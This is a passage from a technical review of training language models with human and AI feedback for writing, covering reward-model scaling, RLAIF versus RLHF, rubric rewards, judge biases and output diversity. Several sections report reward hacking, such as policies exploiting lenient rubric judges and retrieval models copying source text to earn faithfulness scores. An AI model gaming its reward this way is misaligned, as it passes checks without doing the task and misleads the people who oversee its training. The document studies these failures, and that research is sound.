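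To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and fitted smaller ones to between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, but was significantly worse for the larger reward models. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. They selected and reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and used no human preferences, so the rule still needs testing under realistic conditions.

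If the rule holds, extra comparisons soon add little. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. In the best-of-16 example, raising the judge's correlation with true quality from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase the gain by 40 per cent.

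## AI judges as the source of the reward

Human comparisons are expensive, and they go out of date as the policy changes. A language model can judge the same texts for far less money, which is the main appeal of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Models trained this way improve, including at long-form writing, where more imitation had stopped helping. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the rewards, because the judge is often a stronger model than the one that wrote the fine-tuning examples.

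### One training step

1. The system picks a prompt, such as a request for a short story, and the policy writes several responses to it.
2. The judge, a language model with instructions for evaluating text, reads the responses. It either compares two of them and picks the better one, or scores each against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.
3. The system turns the verdicts into one number per response. Developers can train a reward model on the judge's comparisons, just as they would with human ones, or use the judge's verdicts directly as rewards.
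4. The update makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

Rubric scores need a rule for combining them. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, divide the points a response earns by the points available:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k s_k^{\max}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$. A story that earns 8 of 10 points for plot, 6 of 12 for dialogue and 12 of 16 for style gets 26/38, or 0.68. Criteria with longer scales have more weight. A quality that no criterion covers does not affect the total, and a quality that two criteria describe is counted twice.

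As in GRPO, the update measures each response's reward against its group's average, in units of the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Four stories with rewards of 0.60, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.80 get weights of −1.39, −0.28, +0.28 and +1.39. Rewards of 0.690, 0.698, 0.702 and 0.710 would produce the same weights, because the calculation divides by the standard deviation. So when a strong model's responses are about equally good, the judge's random errors can determine which ones the update reinforces.

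### From a list of principles to a substitute for human labels

The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label large numbers of harmful responses. They wrote a short list of principles, the constitution. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses, and a language model chose the response in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers used those choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

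Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two sources of feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They used a large PaLM 2 model as the judge and a much smaller one as the policy, and human raters evaluated the results:

| Task and measure | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
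| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless replies | 88% | 76% |

The supervised model gave harmless replies 64 per cent of the time. When raters compared RLAIF and RLHF directly on the first two tasks, each won about half the time. An AI judge could therefore replace human labellers for these tasks with little or no loss.

These results show that AI and human preferences were about equally useful, but not that either was better than good demonstrations. The supervised summarization model had learned from the same Reddit users' notes that Stiennon and colleagues used, and those notes were easy to improve on.

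### The stronger-teacher objection

For many open models from 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning and the stronger GPT-4 judged responses for the preference stage. Developers credited the feedback for the models' improvement in the second stage. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all of this improvement came from GPT-4 being a stronger teacher than GPT-3.5. Supervised fine-tuning alone, on responses written by GPT-4, outperformed the existing two-stage recipes. The gains from AI feedback also varied widely with the base model, the judge and the method of evaluation.

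A comparison of fine-tuning on a weak teacher's texts with reinforcement learning from a strong judge varies both the training method and the strength of the teacher. In an invented example, the weak teacher's texts average 50 out of 100, and the strong judge's own texts would average 70. A small model fine-tuned on the weak teacher's texts reaches 48. Reinforcement learning with the strong judge takes it to 55, which looks like a gain of 7 points from rewards. But fine-tuning on the judge's own texts might have taken it to 62.

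A fair test therefore needs the same model, or equally strong models, to write the demonstrations and judge the responses. Both methods should use the same prompts, and a judge not used in training should evaluate the results. A stricter test would also have the training judge pick the best of several candidate demonstrations, since choosing among texts is part of reinforcement learning.

Sharma and colleagues got their best results by imitating a better writer, so the objection doesn't support training on noisy human text. Their result fits the earlier finding that the quality of demonstrations matters more than their number. A model that already writes as well as any teacher has no better writer to imitate, but it can still learn from a judge if judging is easier than writing.

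Several results suggest that the judge need not always be stronger than the policy. Lee and colleagues repeated their summarisation experiment with a judge the same size as the policy, and raters still preferred the policy's summaries to those of the supervised model 68 per cent of the time. This shows that the gain does not have to come from a larger model, but the supervised model had learned from Reddit notes, not from the judge's summaries.

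*QUBRIC* (2026), a method for designing prompts and rubrics together, includes an experiment that changed only the judge. Training with a 32-billion-parameter judge produced a policy about as good as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge or a leading commercial model, and all three policies clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning. The paper concludes that applying a given rubric reliably matters more for a judge than general ability. However, the experiment kept the same rubrics and other training data, because regenerating them with a different teacher would have cost too much, so a strong teacher could still have contributed through the rubrics.

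A judge's score also seems to be a poor way to pass on knowledge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), small models learned either to answer short factual questions or to say "I don't know". A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed on almost none of its extra knowledge through the rewards, but judges' systematic errors did carry over to the models they trained. Unlike a demonstration, which can state the right answer, a reward can only reinforce answers the model already gives.

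The judge's standards strongly affected the models' behaviour in the same experiments. At its default setting, one judge accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained on its rewards learned to answer every question. The researchers had to make their judges stricter to give the models an incentive to admit ignorance.

These findings may explain why imitation worked better in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues. A weak model gains a lot from copying sentences and facts it would rarely have produced itself. Once it can produce good text some of the time, a judge can help it do so more often. If so, rewards should be most useful for models that have already learned what they can from strong demonstrations.

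### Long-form writing after imitation stops helping

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, tested models in that position. They started with chat models that had already been through fine-tuning on about 12,000 writing examples, and compared more imitation with reinforcement learning. Their method has three parts:

- Four other models and the policy answer each writing request, and a separate judge scores the answers. Lei and colleagues keep the requests on which the policy is furthest behind the best answer, about 1,500 from each of two datasets.
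- During training, a judge compares each new text with one of these answers, called a reference. The policy earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its text always comes second, because AI judges tend to favour the first text they read.
- When the policy beats a reference, a slightly better one takes its place. The policy's own original answer is included, which gives it an opponent it can beat early on.

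AI models wrote all the references: Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment therefore compares rewards with the imitation of strong AI text, and says nothing directly about human text. Qwen-Plus also served as the judge. The table gives average scores out of 100 on three writing benchmarks, and separately the scores on the one devoted to creative writing:

| Model after each kind of training | Qwen 7B, average | Qwen 7B, creative | Llama 8B, average | Llama 8B, creative |
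|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 69.9 | 49.3 | 65.4 | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuning on writing examples | 82.2 | 70.2 | 84.0 | 77.7 |
| Then more fine-tuning, on the references | 82.0 | 68.9 | 84.1 | 76.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning instead | 84.5 | 73.2 | 87.3 | 82.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the initial imitation training, which added 12 points to one model's average and 19 to the other's. Further imitation training on the references left the averages almost unchanged and lowered both creative writing scores by about a point. Doubling the original examples to 24,000 didn't help the Qwen model either. Reinforcement learning added 2 to 3 points to the averages and 3 to 5 to the creative writing scores.

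This comparison largely answers the objection from Sharma and colleagues. The references came from the judge itself and from other models of comparable or greater ability, so the model trained by imitation wasn't learning from a weaker model than the judge. When Lei and colleagues replaced Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Qwen model's average was 84.3, almost the same as before.

Results with different opponents support the same conclusion. On the broadest benchmark, the Qwen model scored 83.7 before reinforcement learning. Training against fixed references from Qwen-Plus raised the score to 87.0, and training against the model's own original answers raised it to 86.8. The strong references therefore added very little beyond the judge's verdicts. Using only the best available references lowered the score to 82.5. The policy almost never beat them early in training, and a group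 of responses that all lose provides no training signal.

The scores come from AI judges. Lei and colleagues used different judges for the final benchmarks and for the rewards, which reduces the risk that the policy merely learned one judge's preferences. But the model that grades the broadest benchmark also helped select the training requests, so that benchmark isn't fully independent. Five human annotators judged each of 300 pairs of texts, and Qwen-Plus agreed with the majority 75 per cent of the time. Annotators also compared texts written for 100 of the evaluation requests, and the models trained with reinforcement learning won more often than their strongest fine-tuned competitors.

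Training on the rewards did little damage to other abilities. The Qwen model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 71.9 to 69.7 during the first fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning left it at 69.8. On questions about very long documents, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 29.6 to 27.6 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 31.8. A training run took a day on eight graphics processors and cost about $54 in fees for the judge, after a one-time cost of about $609 for the references.

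### Separating rubrics from rewards

In *Writer-R1*, Qwen3-32B writes a rubric for each request in three stages. It first proposes 15 to 20 criteria, then merges them into 5 to 8, and finally describes what a text must do to earn each score. Zhao and colleagues call these mined rubrics. The policy receives the rubric before it writes, during training and when it is used, and a small model learns to produce rubrics for new requests.

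For supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B wrote five responses to each of 15,000 requests, and the policy learned from the one with the highest rubric score. Reinforcement learning followed on about 4,000 other requests, again with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The same model therefore wrote the demonstrations and scored the policy's responses, as the fair test requires. Zhao and colleagues compared several versions of a 4-billion-parameter policy on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1:

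| Training | All writing | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Rubrics written in one go, fine-tuning | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Mined rubrics, fine-tuning | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.047 with either kind of rubric. In literature and art, it added 0.13 with the simpler rubrics and 0.07 with the mined ones, whereas fine-tuning without rubrics had added only 0.02. A stronger judge can't explain these gains. The control is incomplete, though, because reinforcement learning used requests the policy hadn't seen before, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning on those requests would have helped as much. It probably wouldn't have, since extra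 fine-tuning brought little or no improvement in *Writing-RL*, but that paper used other models and data.

The mined rubrics made a bigger overall difference than the rewards did, raising the fine-tuned model's score from 0.725 to 0.816. Part of that gain probably comes from clearer instructions, because this step adds a list of criteria to the prompt as well as using better-chosen demonstrations. Such a list can help without any training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 when it revised its answers with criteria from the small rubric generator. The benchmark also grades each text by criteria written for that request, so a model that has just read a similar list has an advantage.

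Four experts also scored anonymised texts. The average score rose from 0.546 for the original 4-billion-parameter model to 0.708 for the fully trained one, and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter version. The experts used the same criteria as the AI judges and compared only the fully trained models with the originals, so their scores don't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed. On a second benchmark, the smaller model improved overall, but its summarising score fell from 0.736 to 0.685.

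Rubrics replace one vague question about quality with several narrower ones, and a policy can learn to score well on those without writing well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found this with medical and scientific questions. Policies trained with weak judges received much higher rewards, but stronger judges given the same task did not confirm the improvement. The weak judges often gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion or implied something it should have stated. For example, a response that only named two side effects might get full marks on the criterion "names two side effects and explains how to manage them."

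Stronger judges reduced the problem but did not remove it, and they couldn't help when the rubric was incomplete. In some cases, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy while judges without it disagreed. This is a serious limitation for fiction, because it is hard to list in advance everything that might make a story bad.

### Updating the judge with fresh expert feedback

A cheap judge becomes less reliable as the policy learns to exploit its mistakes, and having an expert grade every text is too expensive. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, combine the two. The policy trains against a cheap judge while an expert occasionally grades a small sample of its texts. Training stops when the expert's scores start to fall. The expert then writes detailed feedback on the policy's latest texts, the developers use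 it to correct the judge, and training resumes.

They tried this with Qwen3-8B writing short stories of about 1,000 words and Claude Haiku 4.5 writing plans for experiments in AI safety research. In each case, the cheap judge was a copy of the policy's starting model. The "experts" were also AI models, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans, so the savings are an estimate of what the method might save with human experts.

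In best-of-n sampling, an imperfect judge helps if its scores correlate with true quality, and much the same holds for a small training step. The expected expert score is a sum over possible responses, so such a step changes it by

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y\mid x)\,R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\Big]$$

where $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's score and $\Delta\pi$ is the change in a response's probability. Ye and Benton assume that each probability changes in proportion to its current value and to the cheap judge's weight for that response, $A_{\text{pr}}$. With $\eta$ as the step size, this gives

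$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)]$$

The weights average zero for each prompt, so the expected product of weight and expert score is positive when the two judges' scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, the cheap judge might give four equally likely stories weights of +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. If the expert scores them 60, 70, 50 and 40, the average product is +1.75 and the step improves the policy by the expert's standards, even though the judges have different favourites. If the expert instead scores them 40, 50, 60 and 70, the average is −2.75 and the step makes the policy worse.

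The approximation holds only for a small step. In the experiments, the correlation between the judges fell during training, and in later rounds the expert's scores sometimes declined even while the correlation was still positive. The method therefore checks the correlation throughout the run, not just at the start.

To set a ceiling, Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded texts. This raised the average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans. They report each method's gain as a share of that improvement:

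| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge without corrections | 8% | 39% |
| Cheap judge with new rubrics based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Cheap judge fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Even the uncorrected judge needed occasional expert checks to find the best stopping point. New rubrics helped the story writer mainly in the first round, and later changes to the judge's prompt had little effect. New rubrics didn't help Haiku at all, since it was already a fairly good judge of research plans. Fine-tuning the judge worked much better for both stories and research plans. In the version for stories that needed the least expert grading, the expert graded 3,000 texts at the start and another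 1,500 every 500 training steps.

The written feedback was essential. Ye and Benton trained another judge on the same number of expert grades, but with only the scores, and the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained only on the expert's comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. This suggests that, when the experts are human, an editor's notes on a few thousand stories may be more useful than a much larger set of ratings.

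The story results have two limits that matter for a strong writer. Both policies were weaker than their experts, so the experiments show how to pass on an expert's judgement efficiently, but don't test whether a model can write better than its expert. The same expert supplied both the feedback and the final scores, and no human readers judged the stories. Even direct training on the expert's scores eventually led the policies to produce nearly the same text every time, and Ye and Benton had to stop those runs by hand.

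### High scores from copied text

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and answers questions from them. Developers often evaluate the answers with a judge that checks, for example, whether the documents support them, without having a correct answer to compare them with. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) trained such systems on low-compute measures of the judge's criteria, based on matching words, and then checked the systems' answers against known correct ones.

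The models learned to copy the documents. Copied text is always faithful to its source, so a judge of this kind would rate it highly, even though it may not answer the question. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, accuracy was 51 per cent before training and averaged 21 per cent afterwards, counting only answers the models stated themselves. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74. The same copying appeared in three model families, and with papers published after the models' own training data ended.

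When Nagori only cleaned up the text before scoring it, the copying rate was 27 per cent. Adding a penalty for bad formatting, a common remedy, raised it to 99 per cent. The judge's average scores also became less informative, because a widely used faithfulness test returned no score for 28 to 41 per cent of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for the original model. Accuracy fell because copied text sometimes replaced the answer. When a model answered first and copied afterwards, the only harm was the unnecessary text.

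## How the quality of generated text is measured

Two training methods can swap rank when only the measure changes. Models trained by imitation do well on tests of how closely their output matches human text, while models trained on preferences do well when people or AI judges choose between texts. Each kind of test resembles the training objective of the method that does well on it, so a fair comparison needs several measures.

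### Predicting human text

The measure that takes the least work is perplexity, which needs no judge. Developers compute it on human-written text kept out of training, and it is low if the model assigns that text a high probability. The logarithm of perplexity is the average supervised fine-tuning loss per token, so this test favours models trained to imitate human text.

In the earlier invented case, human writers produce careful and careless replies equally often. If each reply counts as a single token, a model that writes the same mixture has a perplexity of 2 on the human replies, while a model that is careful 99 per cent of the time has a perplexity of about 10. The second model scores far worse, although most readers would rather use it.

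*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in real models. It compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained by RLHF, using nine collections of text. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the text, even when it came from conversations with chat assistants. Further training on each collection did not close the gap. When continuing their own text, the RLHF versions gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. This narrowing worsens a model's perplexity whether the model has stopped writing good texts or bad ones.

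LIMA's perplexity on human text was also a poor guide to the quality of the text it generated, so Zhou and colleagues used 50 examples to choose by hand when to stop training.

### Overlap with a reference text

BLEU and ROUGE are scores that count the words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-L counts only shared words in the same order. Suppose the reference summary is "The storm closed the harbour for two days":

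| Summary (invented case) | Words shared in order | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The storm closed the harbour for ten days | 7 of 8 | No |
| Bad weather shut the port for 48 hours | 2 of 8 | Yes |

The wrong summary scores 0.88 and the right one 0.25. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that simple scores like this can be effective when references are available, as in machine translation. They work poorly for stories and essays, because two good ones may share very little wording. An exact copy of the reference always gets the highest score, so a model that writes something better than the reference gets a lower score.

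### Blind comparison and small samples

In a blind comparison, readers choose the better of two texts without knowing where either came from. Readers can prefer a model's text to the human reference, and this method comes closest to measuring what most developers want to know. But hiring readers is expensive, so the samples are often small.

Suppose readers prefer one model's text in 16 of 18 comparisons, a win rate $\hat p$ of 89 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, is

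$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. With 16 wins in 18, it runs from 67 to 97 per cent. If readers had no real preference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 760 tests. The model is therefore very probably better by these readers' standards, but nobody can tell from this test whether it wins two comparisons in three or nearly all of them.

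The formula is valid only if the comparisons are independent. If three readers each judge the same six pairs of texts, their 18 verdicts contain much less information than verdicts on 18 separate pairs would. If each pair is counted once, five wins in six give an interval of 44 to 97 per cent, which includes 50 per cent. For a win rate as small as 55 per cent, the interval excludes 50 per cent only after about 400 independent comparisons. The interval also accounts only for random variation, and other readers may have different tastes. Expert and lay readers have disagreed, for example, about imitations of well-known authors.

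### What human readers overlook

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what affects a reader's overall rating of a text. Crowd workers rated summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to find.

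Asking raters about each error separately didn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that a model had written for a different request. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, though their instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. A bad general impression can evidently lower the marks on several criteria, which also makes human rubric scores less reliable.

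Tone affected the raters too. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to sound cautious or authoritative, hid these instructions from the raters, and carefully checked some of the texts themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in the models' ordinary output, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers deserve more confidence.

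Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on such ratings can make a model sound more assertive. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, a Cohere model trained on preference scores without on-policy RLHF. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. If the effect is general, blind comparisons overstate how much preference training improves the content of a text.

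*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that voters may also favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis. A model's response speed might sway them too.

### The habits of AI judges

AI judges share some of these weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists tendencies to prefer long answers, attractive formatting, agreement with the user and specific details such as numbers, even when the content is no better.

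These biases vary too much for a single correction. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, GPT-5 preferred the longer response 3.7 percentage points more often than human raters did, on average. The difference was 12.4 points in Spanish, but in English GPT-5 preferred the longer response 4.4 points less often than people did.

Language models used as judges also tend to favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each judge placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. A strong model may prefer its own answer because it is better, so judges need to be compared on the same answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests often failed to separate bias from differences in quality. If a judge favours text like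 its own, it could also favour imitation over reward training when a model from its own family wrote the demonstrations.

Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, so it might also make the model score predictable writing higher when it acts as a judge. More original writing would then score no higher. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested for this preference in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. It compared the base, SFT and DPO versions of each, plus a version of OLMo-2 with a final stage of reinforcement learning. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

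The writing did become more predictable. The other family's base model found the trained OLMo-2 versions' stories 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per token than the OLMo-2 base model's, and for Zephyr the drop was 24 to 25 per cent. Almost all of it came from supervised fine-tuning. To measure the judges' taste, Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted

$$p=a+b\,(s_1-s_2)+c\,(\log \ell_1-\log \ell_2)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge picks the first story, $s$ is a story's average surprise per token and $\ell$ is its length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers predictable stories. When the question was which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the predictable story grew by as much as 1 percentage point. Ten prompts leave a good deal of uncertainty, though, and the data can't exclude growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

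Length had a clearer effect. By the fitted values, doubling a story's length raised the probability that the Zephyr base model would call it better by about 5 percentage points, and raised it by about 12 for the DPO version. For OLMo-2, it lowered the probability by about 5 points before training and 11 afterwards. Display order also affected the verdicts. When the models were asked which story was more creative, the average disagreement between the two orders grew after training from 15 to 37 points in OLMo-2 and from 15 to 21 in Zephyr. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts largely removes this effect.

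The wording of the question made the biggest difference. As a basic check, each judge compared stories with copies that had the same words in random order. The table gives the share of pairs in which it preferred the intact story:

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after SFT | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
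| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after SFT | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr judged the scrambled text more creative 87 per cent of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". These are small models, and stronger judges may not fail in this way. The main experiment had no human ratings of the stories, so it can't show whether a judge that passed the check could also tell which stories were better.

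Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to make Zephyr's stories less predictable without making them worse. Raising the sampling temperature made the story less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but when the two researchers read four of those pairs blind, they preferred the ordinary story every time. One of the less predictable stories contradicted itself about whether a river existed. High surprise is therefore not a measure of originality, just as low perplexity is not a measure of quality.

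An essayist who drafts with an AI model found a much wider gap between human and AI preferences in a small blind test. The essayist preferred human-written text to a model's rewriting 90 per cent of the time, while an AI judge preferred the human text only 5 per cent of the time. If both ranked the same pairs, they agreed on at most 15 per cent of them, compared with about 50 per cent if the judge had chosen at random. When this judge picked the best of five drafts of one paragraph, the essayist thought it was worse than the original. This fits the best-of-n formula with a negative correlation. But the test reflects one person's taste and one set of instructions to the judge, so it can't establish how common the problem is. In a later test on 40 paragraphs, where the essayist recognised some of the originals, the model's text did as well as the human versions after revision with a list of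 stock phrases and several narrow critics.

### Defining bad machine prose

Developers can use a rubric to identify what is wrong with a text, which an overall verdict doesn't show, but only if the rubric's criteria cover what readers dislike. Shaib and colleagues looked for such criteria by studying "slop", the popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI. They asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it, and derived seven criteria from the answers: information density, relevance, factual accuracy, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Structure covers repetition and formulaic sentence patterns.

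Three professional copy-editors then marked faulty passages in news articles, some written by people, and in short answers to search queries. They often marked the same passages, and the overlap between any two editors was 64 to 80 per cent. But they hardly agreed on which whole texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was between −0.12 and 0.11. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is rare, but a measure that corrects for this also showed only poor to fair agreement. The editors agreed much more on factual accuracy and bias than on structure and tone, so scores for prose style may be unreliable even when professionals give them.

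Texts with more passages marked as faulty were still more likely to be called slop overall, with a correlation of 0.63. Irrelevance was the strongest single predictor of that verdict, followed by low information density and poor tone. Problems of style and relevance predicted the verdict in news articles, while factual errors and bad structure predicted it in short answers.

Automatic measures captured little of this. The best set of features used only sentence structure, and it ranked a slop text above a non-slop text about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. These models labelled 3 to 8 per cent of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about 35 per cent. The models' agreement with the editors was close to chance, but this is weak evidence against them because the editors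 barely agreed with each other. The low rate is more worrying, because a policy trained with a judge that finds so few bad texts would rarely be penalised for writing them.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, count constructions that earlier research has linked to reading difficulty, instead of relying on verdicts about quality. These include stacks of three or more nouns, long distances between grammatically related words, and nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar it". They also count verbs that normally need a living subject but have an inanimate one, and pairs of words that never appear in a collection of human text. They compared conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models with human writing.

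All nine recent models in the study used more inanimate subjects of this kind and more rare word combinations than the human writers. Most also used longer grammatical dependencies and more stacked nouns in conversation. To check whether the subject matter was responsible, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves its meaning but replaces much of its wording. Most of the difficult constructions became less common, so the models could have said the same things more simply. The effects were smaller in essays. The human texts were not always a close match, since film and television subtitles stood in for chat. The study also didn't measure how well readers understood the models' texts.

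Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on rewards for correct answers, combined with pressure to use fewer tokens. People tend to prefer longer responses, so training on human preferences is a less likely cause. As a demonstration, they used reinforcement learning with a length penalty to train a small model to turn structured data into sentences. Without a KL penalty, the model left out an optional "that" more than 98 per cent of the time in the constructions it trained on, and it also shortened similar constructions it hadn't seen. People leave the word out or keep it depending on the context. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce this habit, but not that it did in the commercial models. Newer models can also improve, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in 19 of 21 comparisons with Opus 5.

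### Range as well as quality

Most of these measures score texts one or two at a time. A model could win most of its comparisons by writing nearly the same good story for everyone who asks for one, so developers also need to measure how much its texts differ from one another.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from a supervised model and an RLHF model, both based on LLaMA 7B, and used three measures:

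- The first counts distinct words and short phrases, with a correction for length.
- The second uses a language model to represent each summary as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and subtracts the average similarity between these lists from 1.
- The third checks how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another.

GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries to be better than the supervised model's, but the RLHF summaries of any one post were much less varied on the first two measures. There was no meaningful difference on the third. Across different posts, the RLHF model was only slightly less varied than the supervised one. A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, lowered both quality and variety.

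Repeated phrases show the same narrowing. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt from an RLHF model, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 of them on average.

Rewards are not the only cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through 15 tasks. One version, Think, learned from reasoning examples written by two AI models. Another, Instruct, started from Think's fine-tuned model and learned from a broader set of examples. The table shows changes in variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

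| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in the first two versions, but its examples came from AI models, so the result doesn't show that human demonstrations would narrow a model as much. In creative writing, Think and Instruct won more than 97 per cent of comparisons with the base model, according to an AI judge, but their variety of meaning fell by about 63 per cent. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept almost all their variety but won only about half their comparisons, probably because their rewards didn't cover creative writing.

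Fine-tuning may mostly expose preferences that the base model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a Llama base model on LIMA's examples and 30 metaphors that taught only the format. When asked for metaphors on five other topics, the model returned to favourite images for most of them, such as time as a river. Adding one metaphor that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and 48 per cent of the model's answers still used the river. The model adopted an implausible metaphor only after five to seven copies were added. However, a single example that used a topic's favourite image raised that image's share to between 48 and 92 per cent. A few unusual human texts in a large training set may therefore do little to widen a model's range.

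The choice of measure matters for variety as well. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among bad texts is worthless. For two stories $g$ and $g'$, they multiply the difference between them by the quality of each:

$$d(g,g')=V(g)\,V(g')\,\big(1-\text{Sim}(g,g')\big)$$

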